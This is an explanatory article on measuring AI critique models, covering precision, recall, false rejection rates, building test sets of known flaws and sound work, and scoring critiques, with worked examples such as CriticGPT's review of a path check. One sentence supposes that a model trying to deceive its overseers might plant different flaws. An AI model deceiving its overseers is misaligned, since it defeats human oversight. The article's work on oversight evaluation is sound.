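# Precision, recall and hallucinated flaws in model-written critiques

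## What critique models do and the two ways they fail

A critique model, or critic, is a language model that takes a task and an answer to it and reports problems in the answer. The answer might be a program, a proof, a summary or a scientific paper, written by a person or another model. The critic's full output on one answer is a critique, and each problem it reports is a claim. Usually a person reads the claims and decides what to do about the answer, but some systems act on the claims automatically.

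A critic can fail by missing a real problem, or by reporting one that does not exist or is too minor to be worth raising. Settings that reduce the first failure tend to increase the second, so whoever builds or tunes a critic has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional error caught, and needs a way to count both.

### Why evaluators use critics

People miss flaws even when their only task is to find them, though model-written critiques help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), paid labelers looked for faults in summaries, some of which other labelers had written to mislead. Labelers working alone found the intended flaw in a misleading summary 27% of the time, compared with 45% when they had model-written critiques.

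Human reviewers can miss bugs even when they have expertise and time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to review short pieces of model-written code that other contractors had inserted bugs into. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took around fifty minutes per example, but they caught substantially fewer of the bugs than language models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews (people without a critic model's help wrote fewer comments), then to gaps in knowledge of particular libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

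OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) argues that as models improve, their mistakes become subtler and harder for human raters to spot. Professionals can also miss fabrications. The cases in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) include fabricated references that reviewers missed in papers at leading conferences, and a court filing with non-existent precedents that neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court caught.

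More recently, the volume of work to review has become a pressing reason. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and that customers said many proposed changes were skimmed rather than read closely. Anthropic's critic flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed it. Anthropic sells this critic and chose the anecdote. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a similar bottleneck in mathematics, where models can now write papers faster than people can referee them. It also presents OSVerify, a checking system that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that had already been through OpenAI's internal review. Experts confirmed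 the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision.

### A critique of a file-path check

McAleese and colleagues print one critique that shows a good deal of what can go right and wrong. The task asks for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. GPT-4 answered with code that, in condensed form, looks like this:

```python
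def get_file_object(path):
    safe = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith(safe):
        raise FileAccessError
    try:
        return open(full, "r")
    except FileNotFoundError:
        print("File not found.")
    except Exception as e:
        print(f"An error occurred: {e}")
```

The critic was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise answers. It received the task and the code, and returned comments on specific lines.

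Its first comment correctly criticizes the `startswith` test. The test compares characters without checking where a directory's name ends. The path `/safedir_old/secrets.txt` begins with `/safedir`, so the function opens the file. The comment also mentions symbolic links, which are directory entries that redirect to another file. The function will follow a link inside `/safedir` to anywhere on the disk. Both problems let a path get around the task's only restriction, so the flaw is real. Python's developers have deprecated `commonprefix`, a library function with the same character-by-character weakness, because, according to Python's documentation, it makes such vulnerabilities easy to introduce by accident.

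Even this comment is imperfect. The replacement it names, `commonpath`, fixes the first flaw because it compares whole directory names, but it doesn't resolve links. The code would have to do that separately with `realpath`, a function in Python's *os.path* module.

The second comment objects that the function opens files only for reading, so callers cannot use it to write. That is true, but the task never asked for writing. The objection is a nitpick, a claim that is true but too minor to deserve the reader's attention. The same comment also warns about opening files without a specific mode, but the code does specify one, `"r"`, so the comment is part nitpick and part mistake. The third comment says that printed error messages might expose internal details and that the code catches every kind of exception. This has some merit, but the comment presents a small matter as a security risk. McAleese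 and colleagues note that CriticGPT overstated the severity of the issues other than the first.

Now suppose the critic had added that a caller can escape with the path `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, where `..` means "go up one directory". This would be a hallucinated flaw, a report of a problem that does not exist. According to Python's documentation, `abspath` normalises the path first, which turns the string into `/etc/passwd`. That does not begin with `/safedir`, so the function under review refuses it. The claim sounds right because the trick defeats many naive path checks, and a reader could dismiss it only by knowing or looking up what `abspath` does. I made up this example, but real ones occur. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment in another CriticGPT critique, of some encryption code, is a hallucinated bug.

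An omission is harder to notice because nothing in the critique points to it. If CriticGPT had returned only its second and third comments, a reader who trusted the list would have tidied the error messages and missed the security hole.

Researchers often count nitpicks and hallucinated flaws together as spurious claims, but some separate them. In Liu's account of OSVerify, one agent proposes errors and another labels each one as not real, minor or substantial, which is nearly the same division as the one above.

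### Precision, recall, F1 and false rejection

Precision is the share of a critic's claims that identify real flaws. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. If the faulty path check counts as the only real flaw in the file function, CriticGPT's three comments have a precision of 1 out of 3 and a recall of 1 out of 1. Adding the imaginary `..` attack would lower precision to 1 out of 4.

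These figures count nitpicks as errors. A scorer who asked only whether each claim was broadly true might give the original three comments a precision of 100% instead of 33%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how the scorer treated nitpicks.

Recall is hard to measure for a different reason. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real work. Researchers usually measure recall against reference flaws, which someone inserted or had already found. They can also ask people to rate a critique's comprehensiveness, meaning whether it left out any clear and severe problem. That rating is a proxy for recall, and it depends on the rater noticing what the critic missed.

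Many critics also accept or reject the answer as a whole. For these verdicts, precision is the share of rejected answers that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty answers that the critic rejects. Verdicts also make it possible to count the sound answers (those with no real flaw) that the critic correctly accepts, whereas there is no sensible way to count the non-existent flaws it didn't report. The false rejection rate is the share of sound answers that the critic rejects.

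Here is a made-up critic reviewing 100 answers, 10 of them faulty:

| | Critic rejects | Critic accepts | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty answers | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound answers | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Across the rows, recall is 9/10, or 90%, and the false rejection rate is 9/90, or 10%. In the first column, 9 of the 18 rejections are right, so precision is 50%.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

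F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For this critic, F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 / 1.4, or about 0.64. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a critic cannot get a high F1 by doing well on only one. But F1 gives missed flaws and false alarms equal weight, and the people using the critic may weigh them very differently.

Scoring a critic only on its verdict can also overrate it. A critic that rejected the file function solely because of the imaginary `..` attack would get credit for a correct rejection, even though its only claim was false.

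### Why longer lists catch more and invent more

Suppose a critic ranks the possible flaws in an answer from most to least likely. Reporting more of them can't lower recall, because the flaws it has already found still count. Precision falls if the added claims are right less often than the earlier ones, as is usually the case further down the list. For example, if an answer has four real flaws and the first three claims identify two of them, precision is 67% and recall is 50%. If the next five claims identify one more, recall rises to 75% and precision drops to 38%.

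The tension between finding real flaws and inventing false ones is about as old as the method. Saunders and colleagues trained models on human-written critiques of summaries to help people supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard to evaluate directly. They already observed that too many invalid critiques would waste the labelers' time. Because their critic had to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, they used separate scores to judge whether to ask for a critique and whether the result was good. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues applied the approach to code. They found that the chance of catching a bug rose with the number of claims, and that models which hallucinated bugs more often also caught more of the real ones. They likened this to the trade-off between precision and recall, and tuned it with Force Sampling Beam Search, a search procedure that adjusts the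 length of critiques without retraining the critic. They did not know which setting was best for the people reading the critiques.

Newer critics show the same pattern. One way to lengthen the list is to run the critic several times and keep every objection, and Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured what this buys on 110 defective programs and 150 correct ones. A single reading flagged 10.7% of the defective programs. Across eight readings, at least one flagged 30.0% of them, but also 16.0% of the correct programs. Pooling twenty readings from three model families brought the figures to 48.2% and 36.0%. In counts, that is a move from 33 faulty and 24 correct programs flagged to 53 and 54, so precision on this mix fell from 58% to 50%. (The low recall is partly by design, since every defective program had already passed the tests that came with its task.)

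Dong concludes that a recall figure does not carry over to another setting without the false-positive rate at which it was obtained. Many results omit that rate. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best AI system caught 71. Litvak acknowledges not measuring false positives, so a reader cannot tell whether the system made 80 claims or 800 to catch those 71 errors.

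The trade-off between precision and recall applies to a given critic with given information, and a better critic can improve on both. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), a model that could explore the whole code repository and run code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than it did when it saw only the proposed change.

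### How rare flaws turn a good critic into a noisy one

Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of the reviewed work that is faulty. Suppose the critic from the table, which rejects 90% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones, reviews 1,000 answers, of which 10 are faulty. It still catches 9 of the faulty answers, but it also rejects 99 of the 990 sound ones. Only 9 of its 108 rejections are right, so precision drops from 50% to about 8%, and F1 drops from 0.64 to 0.15. Recall and the false rejection rate stay the same.

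With recall *r*, false rejection rate *f* and prevalence *p*, the general relation is:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

On a test set that is half faulty, the same critic would have a precision of 90%. Anyone who tunes a critic on such a set and then deploys it on work where one item in a hundred is faulty should expect much lower precision. Reaching even 50% at that prevalence, with recall unchanged, would require cutting the false rejection rate from 10% to about 0.9%. The formula also implies that a critic's precision falls as the work it reviews gets better.

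Current models have much lower error rates than this made-up critic, at least on short programs, but the effect is still large. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models review short Python and Java functions and return a verdict, an explanation and a fix. After Farrag corrected faulty labels in the test material, the models had wrongly rejected 5.9% of the correct programs and wrongly accepted 0.8% of the buggy ones. If 30% of submitted programs were buggy, 12.1% of the rejected programs would be correct. If 10% were buggy, that share would be 34.7%. Using the same error rates in the formula, with 1% of programs buggy, gives about 85%.

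## Building a test set of known flaws and sound work

Computing a critic's recall or false rejection rate requires knowing beforehand which answers are faulty and which are sound. Test set builders must decide where the flaws will come from, how to describe them so that a scorer can recognise a match, and how much evidence they need to call an item sound. Faulty items mislabelled as sound are easy to overlook, and in one well-documented case they more than doubled the measured rate of false alarms.

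### Inserting flaws

Someone who inserts a flaw into a piece of work knows where it is. McAleese and colleagues called this tampering and used it for most of CriticGPT's training data and for one of its two test sets. A contractor edited code that ChatGPT had written to introduce a subtle bug, then wrote the reference description of the bug as if they had caught it in code review. The contractor also ran a critic on the altered code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once.

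OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this last check, but the researchers found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. A bug that the critic catches nine times out of ten will usually fail the check, because the critic will catch it in all three runs about 73% of the time if the runs are independent. A bug that the critic catches half the time will pass in seven cases out of eight. Because the check removes bugs that one particular critic catches easily, that critic will look worse on the finished set than another of equal ability.

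A known bug gives raters something definite to look for, and they agree with one another more when they have one. Using unmodified answers would have been less work, but many of them contain no severe flaw. When one does, a rater may not notice that a critique has left it out. Raters may also be unable to check an obscure claim.

Edited code might also contain a cue that lets a critic spot the tampering without understanding the bug. To test for this, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small models struggled, which suggests there was no trivial cue.

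The second test set, Human Detected Bugs, came from ordinary ChatGPT training data. It holds programming answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. These bugs are natural, because a model produced them without being asked to, but they were less severe than the inserted ones. They were also easier to find, as one would expect of bugs that a person had already caught. People who reviewed the code without help wrote comprehensive critiques more often on this set.

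Neither the inserted bugs nor the detected bugs are a fair sample of the errors that models make. The inserted bugs are only those that contractors thought of, and the detected bugs leave out whatever the first rater missed. The version of CriticGPT trained without the later search step learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, so testing it only on inserted bugs would have made it look better than it was.

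### Collecting flaws from real work

A test set can include natural flaws that reviewers missed as well as ones they caught. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built such a set, CRBugBench, from the history of 98 open-source projects. Half of its 1,000 tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer pointed out before the change entered the main code. The other half contain a bug that got through review and was reported and fixed later.

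The researchers traced escaped bugs to their origins with SZZ, an algorithm that links the lines a fix altered to the earlier change that last touched them. SZZ makes mistakes because the last change to a line may have been a harmless tidy-up, so a language model checked 1,168 of these links and kept 736.

In its top five comments, the study's best critic, which ran on Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed. A test set of only caught bugs would therefore have overstated how well the critic finds bugs that people miss.

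Mining review discussions for bugs takes a lot of filtering. Yang and colleagues sampled 8,639 discussions and obtained 865 usable bugs. They then examined 40 finished tasks by hand and judged 37 valid, meaning that the bug was real and a reviewer could have found it from the available material. If that share holds across the set, even a perfect critic would appear to miss several per cent of the bugs.

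Bugs with a public history also raise the problem of leakage, since the critic may find the fix online. Yang and colleagues deleted each repository's history after the point of review, restricted internet access, and didn't tell the critic that a bug existed. These steps don't help if a model saw the fix during training. As a partial check, they built 800 more tasks from a large company's private repositories, and performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Memorised fixes might account for some of the drop, but the bugs also differed, with only 22.8% of the private ones visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% of the public ones. Yang and colleagues advise teams to build a test set from their own repositories, which seems right given the drop in performance.

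Outside code, corrections and retractions can point to known flaws, as bug fixes do in code. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* presents SPOT, a set of 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt an erratum or a retraction. SPOT's builders checked the errors with the papers' authors and with human annotators.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) covers medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and Lojban (a constructed language). Experts either confirmed each solution as correct or marked what was wrong with it. The flaws come from several sources. For medical exam questions, a model made all the errors without being asked to. For graduate-level science questions, experts wrote the flawed solutions themselves, and for questions about theorems, models generated the flawed versions. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that flaws introduced on purpose are somewhat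 artificial, and that a model trying to deceive its overseers might make different ones.

### Describing each flaw

A critic can correctly judge that a solution is flawed but misidentify the flaw, so Recchia and colleagues scored the two separately. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error. They also assembled arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reason, and asked models to identify the flaw in each argument. The best model succeeded 40.1% of the time. Human experts succeeded 26.4% of the time, partly because they often disagreed about what the problem was.

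Recording only a flaw's location can be too rigid, because people can reasonably disagree about which step contains the error. A mistaken assumption in one step, for example, may do no harm until three steps later. Recchia and colleagues gave o3 the correct and the flawed solution to each science question, both labelled, and asked it to describe the first error. Its answer matched the expert's 78.5% of the time. Some questions were too ambiguous to use, and experts marked 222 of 319 medical items as reliable.

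Broad categories can also cause a correct diagnosis to be scored as wrong. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, sorted bugs into six types, such as missing logic and value misuse, and checked whether models' explanations named the right type. One of their examples is a function that counts the digits of a number by removing them one at a time. Its loop should run until the number reaches zero, but it stops at 12. The model explained the error and gave the right fix, but it got no credit for the diagnosis because it called the bug missing logic and the label was value misuse.

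Across models and benchmarks, between 38% and 75% of explanations matched the labelled type. Farrag later had model judges check more directly whether the explanation pointed to the change that had made the program faulty, and they judged that it did in 99.5% of correct rejections. The models under test were also newer, so the change in scoring doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a person fixing the loop needs to know about the 12 and doesn't need the category.

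*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical format. Each reference flaw in its set of code changes has a location, a description of the problem and a proposed remedy. The remedy helps a scorer decide whether two differently worded comments are about the same problem.

Each flaw's description should also state its severity. If a test set counts a missing comment as a reference flaw, it rewards critics for nitpicking. Zeng and colleagues dropped changes whose only recorded problems concerned formatting or documentation. This and other filtering raised the share of problems that affect what the software does from less than 15% of the raw material to 31.8%.

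### Certifying sound work

A test set made only of faulty items can't measure false alarms on sound work. A critic that rejected everything would have perfect recall on such a set. Checking individual claims doesn't solve the problem, because a benchmark may not list every real flaw. The Claude Opus 5 critic made about six comments on each CRBugBench change, and the benchmark checks them against one known bug. Comments that don't match that bug might describe real bugs that nobody recorded, nitpicks or invented flaws, so Yang and colleagues present their benchmark as a test of recall.

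Zeng and colleagues included 500 sound code changes alongside 500 faulty ones. To select the sound ones, they started with changes for which human reviewers had requested no revisions. A language model read the full discussion of each change three times, and the researchers kept the change only if all three readings agreed. They then used the SZZ algorithm to find and remove changes with problems that reviewers had missed and someone had fixed later. Finally, two annotators independently checked each remaining change and discussed their disagreements.

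They also resampled the sound changes to be similar in size to the faulty ones. Larger changes are more likely to contain problems, so a critic could otherwise score well by objecting to anything long. After resampling, the faulty changes touched 6.3 files on average and the sound ones 6.9, with similar numbers of lines added and removed.

Zeng and colleagues count every comment on a sound change as a false positive. This is too strict, because a change with a bug that nobody has noticed yet would pass all of their checks. Although one failing input proves that a program is faulty, no number of passing tests proves that it is sound, so any test set that relies on tests to identify sound work has this problem.

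A test set also needs enough sound items to measure a critic's false rejection rate precisely. FindTheFlaws has 62 correct solutions among its reliable medical items. A critic whose true rate of false rejection is 5% would wrongly reject about three of them, and the standard error of the measured rate would be √(0.05 × 0.95 / 62), or almost 3 percentage points. With 500 sound items, the standard error would be about 1 point.

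More items don't help if the labels are wrong. Suppose that a share *e* of the supposedly sound items is really faulty, and that the critic rejects a share *r* of those. If its true false rejection rate is *f*, the measured rate will be:

measured rate = (1 − *e*)*f* + *er*

Faulty items mislabelled as sound raise a critic's measured false rejection rate, and they raise it more for critics that catch more flaws. Suppose one in ten of the items labelled sound is faulty. A good critic that rejects 3% of sound work and 90% of faulty work would have a measured false rejection rate of 11.7%, almost four times the true figure. A poor critic that also rejects 3% of sound work but only 20% of faulty work would have a measured rate of 4.7%.

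Running the programs is an obvious way to check the labels for code, but *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 papers and found that few evaluations of code review do this.

### An audit of programs labelled correct

Jin and Chen measured how often models reject correct code. They took short programming tasks from three public benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) and paired a correct program with a buggy one for each task. Five models judged every program under three prompts. The first prompt asked only for a verdict, the second added an explanation, and the third added both an explanation and a fix.

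The longer prompts made most of the models stricter. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict, and 73.2% when it also had to explain and repair. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the false rejection rate rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, but the share of buggy programs the models accepted fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. Jin and Chen concluded that asking for fixes encourages models to find faults that aren't there. They noted that this assumes the benchmarks' reference programs are correct.

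Farrag replicated the study in November 2026 with six newer models and examined that assumption. The released MBPP test code turned out to have this form (the assertions here are made up):

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(5) == 15
    assert candidate(6) == 21
    assert candidate(0) == 0
```

Nothing in the file calls `check`, so the assertions never run and any program that loads will pass. The verification step had passed all 533 MBPP programs labelled correct and also 252 labelled buggy. When Farrag ran the assertions, 507 of the programs labelled correct passed and none of the buggy ones did.

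The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 distinct tasks, so each reference program appeared about six times. Eight reference programs that failed stronger tests accounted for 46 pairs. More than half of the distinct programs labeled buggy didn't compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompts told models to ignore. Once Farrag restored the indentation, 28 of them were identical to a program that appeared to be correct. A model that followed its instructions and accepted one of these would have lost a point.

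Farrag then kept only programs whose labels agreed with the strongest public tests, and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. This audited set had 424 correct programs and 612 buggy ones. Its labels were still unreliable. For example, the reference program for one MBPP task passed the audit despite being wrong. The task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not a multiple of 7.

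Farrag checked disputed programs against their written requirements, ran counterexamples, and eventually found that 79 of the 424 "correct" programs fail on valid inputs. Many of the 79 were Java translations with faults such as integer overflow. The last large batch of checks exposed 39 of them, and in 29 of those cases a model had already rejected the program and identified the defect.

The false rejection rates at each stage were:

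| Labels | Models | Verdict alone | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original | Jin and Chen's five | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Original | Farrag's six | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Audited | Farrag's six | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Adjudicated (defective programs removed) | Farrag's six | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The largest drop, from 60.7% to 20.3%, did not come from the audit, because both figures use the original programs and scoring. Farrag used newer models with different settings and can't say how much each change contributed. The next step reflects better labels, the added Java programs and a stricter way of reading verdicts. The last step, from 16.0% to 5.9%, comes from correcting the labels, which showed that most of the apparent false alarms on the audited set were correct rejections. The formula above gives about the same 16.0% if the models rejected roughly 60% of the 79 defective programs.

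The adjudicated figures may be slightly too low. Farrag looked mainly at programs that some model had rejected, and every defect found there removes apparent false alarms. A defective program that every model accepted would probably stay in the set and count as a correct acceptance, so Farrag treats the audited figures as the main result. The adjudicated figures also depend on what counts as a defect. Twenty-nine programs fail only at a numeric limit, and treating those as sound raises the two rates to 5.0% and 8.7%.

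Jin and Chen were right about the direction of the prompt's effect. On the audited set, all six of Farrag's models rejected more programs when asked for an explanation and a fix, and this prompt produced roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as many false rejections in every row of the table. But the absolute increase, which determines how much extra checking a team has to do, shrank from 18.8 percentage points to 2.2.

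Jin and Chen also classified 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting programs the benchmarks labeled correct. Nearly half claimed a logic error, and 14% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Given the defects that Farrag found in the same benchmarks, some of those logic errors were probably real.

The richer prompt also produced useful fixes. When Farrag's models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the task's tests, or 85.1% on the two most demanding test suites. If 10 programs in every 100 were buggy, the prompt would produce about nine working fixes and two extra false rejections. That looks worthwhile for a developer who reads the critique. An automated gate that uses only the verdict would make the extra false rejections but catch hardly any more bugs, since both prompts caught about 99% of them. Applying the fixes automatically would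 be risky, because 29% of the fixes that models proposed for programs still considered correct after adjudication failed the tests or didn't run.

Few teams can examine every label this closely. Stanford AI Lab describes a method that uses statistics on how models answer each question to flag suspicious ones for expert review. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. The method could miss errors that the models share, so it makes sense to check some unflagged questions too.

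### A checklist for a usable test set

- Take flaws from more than one source, including some that escaped an earlier review, and report recall separately for each.
- If a critic helped to select the flaws, record which one, and don't compare it with others on that set.
- For each flaw, write down where it is, what goes wrong, how severe it is and, if possible, an input or argument that demonstrates it. Accept more than one location where experts disagree.
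- Include sound items that match the faulty ones in size and kind. If you expect false rejection rates of a few per cent, use several hundred.
- Run every test on the faulty items and confirm that it fails. This would have exposed the MBPP problem immediately.
- Count distinct tasks, and remove repeated copies before scoring.
- Have someone check a random sample of the sound items, including ones that every critic accepted, as well as the ones that critics rejected.
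- Decide before scoring whether failures on extreme inputs count as flaws, and set aside items whose requirements are ambiguous.
- Hide later fixes from the critic, and don't tell it whether an item is faulty.
- Draw some items from the work the critic will actually review, and estimate how much of that work is faulty, since precision depends on it.

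## Scoring a critique for what it caught and what it invented

A test set supplies known flaws, but a critique is free text, so someone has to decide which of its claims match those flaws and what to do with claims that match none. The made-up critique below has a precision of 20% to 80%, depending on the method.

The task is to write a function that returns the average amount of a customer's orders, ignores cancelled orders, and returns 0 if no orders remain. The answer under review is:

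```python
def average_order(orders, customer):
    total = 0
    for o in orders:
        if o.customer == customer:
            total += o.amount
    return total / len(orders)
```

It has three real flaws. It divides by the number of everyone's orders, it counts cancelled orders, and it crashes on an empty list. The critic makes five claims:

1. The function divides by the number of all orders, not the customer's orders.
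2. It crashes if the list is empty.
3. `o` is an unclear variable name.
4. Python's `sum` would make the loop shorter.
5. `total` keeps its value from one call to the next.

The first two claims are right and important, and the next two are nitpicks. The last is a hallucinated flaw, since the function sets `total` to 0 every time it runs. If nitpicks count as errors, precision is 2/5 (40%), recall is 2/3 (67%), and F1 is 0.50.

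A scorer rarely knows this much. Suppose the person who built the test set listed the wrong divisor and the cancelled orders as flaws but missed the empty list.

### Rating the whole critique

To evaluate CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- Did it point out the reference bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain at least one nitpick?
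- Does it contain at least one fake problem (a hallucinated flaw)?
- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, relative to the other critiques of the same answer?

On the first four questions, 4 means "I'm unsure" and the ends of the scale mean a definite yes or no, so the rating measures how sure the rater is. A 7 for fake problems means the rater is certain the critique contains at least one, and a critique with six would also get a 7.

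The example critique should get a 7 for mentioning the wrong divisor and a 1 for mentioning the cancelled orders. It should also get the worst score for missed problems and a 7 for both nitpicks and fake problems. These ratings accurately reflect the critique's flaws, but a reader couldn't tell from them that two of its five claims are worth acting on.

Asking whether a critique contains "at least one" fake problem also penalises long critiques. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others. A critique with two claims has a 19% chance of containing a hallucinated flaw, and a critique with ten claims has a 65% chance, although 90% of the claims are sound in both cases. This measure can even rank a less precise critic above a more precise one. A critic that makes eight claims, each with an 8% chance of being hallucinated, will fail more often (49%) than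 one that makes two claims with a 20% chance each (36%).

McAleese and colleagues found many more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs in model-written critiques than in human ones. But in one part of their training data, model critiques averaged 310 tokens (word fragments) and human critiques 126, so the difference in length may explain some of the gap.

Contractors agreed more about whether a critique included the reference bug than about whether it contained nitpicks or was comprehensive. So the form measures recall of a known flaw more reliably than it measures spurious claims. They also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for ordinary low-rated answers.

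To reduce this noise, McAleese and colleagues showed each contractor four critiques of the same answer side by side, without naming their sources. Raters are more consistent within such a comparison than across separate tasks. The researchers then converted the pairwise results into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. If critics A and B have scores *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the estimated chance that a contractor prefers A is:

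P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400))

On bugs that people had already detected, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 91 Elo points. Elo scores only compare critics with each other, so a critic can have the highest score even when most of its claims are wrong, as long as the others are worse.

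A model can also rate critiques. In *CriticEval*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score critiques from 1 to 10 against an expert-checked reference critique, whose own score was fixed at 8. GPT-4's scores tracked human judgments closely, but much less so without the reference. An overall score is convenient for ranking critics, but it can't show whether a critique lost marks for missing a flaw or for inventing one.

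### Counting true statements

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, developed a finer-grained method called MetaCritique. GPT-4 first writes its own answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review. It then splits both critiques into atomic information units, the smallest statements that make sense alone, and labels each one. The scores are:

precision = true units in the critique / all units in the critique

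recall = reference units that the critique covers / all units in the reference critique

F1 is again the harmonic mean of the two.

GPT-4 agreed with human labels on 88% to 89% of precision judgments and 85% to 87% of recall judgments. A person who had not taken part in the labelling did about as well on a sample of 100 units. GPT-4's accuracy on the precision judgments fell by about 3 to 6 percentage points when it didn't write a reference answer first.

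If each claim in the example is one unit, four of the five are true and precision is 80%. That is double the 40% above, because MetaCritique checks only whether a unit is true. The remark about `o` counts as much as the one about the wrong divisor, and so would a description of what the loop does. A critic could raise its precision by padding its critiques with safe statements.

Recall depends on what GPT-4 put in the reference critique. Suppose it listed all three real flaws and the missing docstring (a description at the top of the function). The example critique covers two of these four units, so its recall is 50% and its F1 is 0.62.

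Scoring against a long, model-written reference probably puts human critics at a disadvantage. Human critiques averaged 3.3 units, compared with 7.0 for GPT-4's references. They had the highest average precision of the sources tested, 83.2%, but their recall was only 60.7%. Their F1 was 64.0%, below the 71.1% of AUTO-J, a small open model. Some of the missing units were presumably real omissions, but a reviewer who names only the one problem worth fixing also loses recall for every minor point in GPT-4's reference.

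The human F1 differs from 70.2%, the harmonic mean of 83.2% and 60.7%, probably because Sun and colleagues computed F1 for each critique and then averaged the scores. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which scores critics against planted errors, uses this procedure and warns that the result differs from the harmonic mean of the averages. In MetaCritique, the order of averaging changes the human score by about 6 points, so F1 scores from two studies are comparable only if both averaged in the same way.

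### Matching claims to reference flaws

Most tests of code review match claims against a list of reference flaws. A matching claim is a hit, an unmatched claim is a false alarm, and an unmatched reference flaw is a miss. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) used this method to compare five models on 150 code changes.

The scoring program first compares locations. A claim counts as a hit if it names the same file as a reference flaw, is within five lines of it, and has a compatible type (for example, "bug" is compatible with "logic"). A claim in a file with no reference flaw counts as a false alarm. Claude Opus 4.6 judges the remaining cases, about 30% of the total, and can give half credit for a partial match.

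The location check saves money, but nobody reads the claims it settles. A hallucinated bug can count as a hit if it is three lines from the real one. An accurate claim can count as a false alarm if it points to where another file calls the faulty function, and the flaw then also counts as missed.

Model judges also make mistakes, and Khan and colleagues list uncalibrated metrics among the main weaknesses of code review benchmarks. Checking a judge doesn't take much work. For *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security labelled 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing the judge's decisions. The judge's decisions matched their labels on 48 findings, and it had wrongly rejected the other two. The researchers then checked every match the judge accepted in the full evaluation and found one error.

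*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result on a related task, in which the judge matched review comments to the changes developers made afterwards. Experts disagreed with the judge on 16 of the 111 pairs they could decide. The judge had missed nine real matches and accepted seven false ones.

In the example, only the first claim matches a recorded flaw. Precision is 1/5 (20%), recall is 1/2 (50%), and F1 is 0.29.

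Ordinary F1 counts a crash and a spelling mistake equally, so Kumar and colleagues also report an F1 weighted by severity. Critical findings count 4, high 2, medium 1 and low 0.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the higher ordinary F1 (0.365 against 0.343 for Claude Sonnet 4.6), but Sonnet had the higher weighted F1 (0.543 against 0.485).

Suppose the wrong divisor is a critical flaw and the cancelled orders are a high-severity one. Weighted recall is then 4/6, or 67%. If the critic labelled its five claims critical, medium, low, low and high, in that order, weighted precision is 4/8, or 50%, and F1 rises to 0.57. Precision would have been 62% if the critic had labelled its hallucinated flaw "low" instead of "high", so it is safer to have someone else assign the severities.

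| Scoring method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full knowledge, nitpicks count as errors | 40% | 67% | 0.50 |
| MetaCritique | 80% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Matching to recorded flaws | 20% | 50% | 0.29 |
| Matching with severity weights | 50% | 67% | 0.57 |

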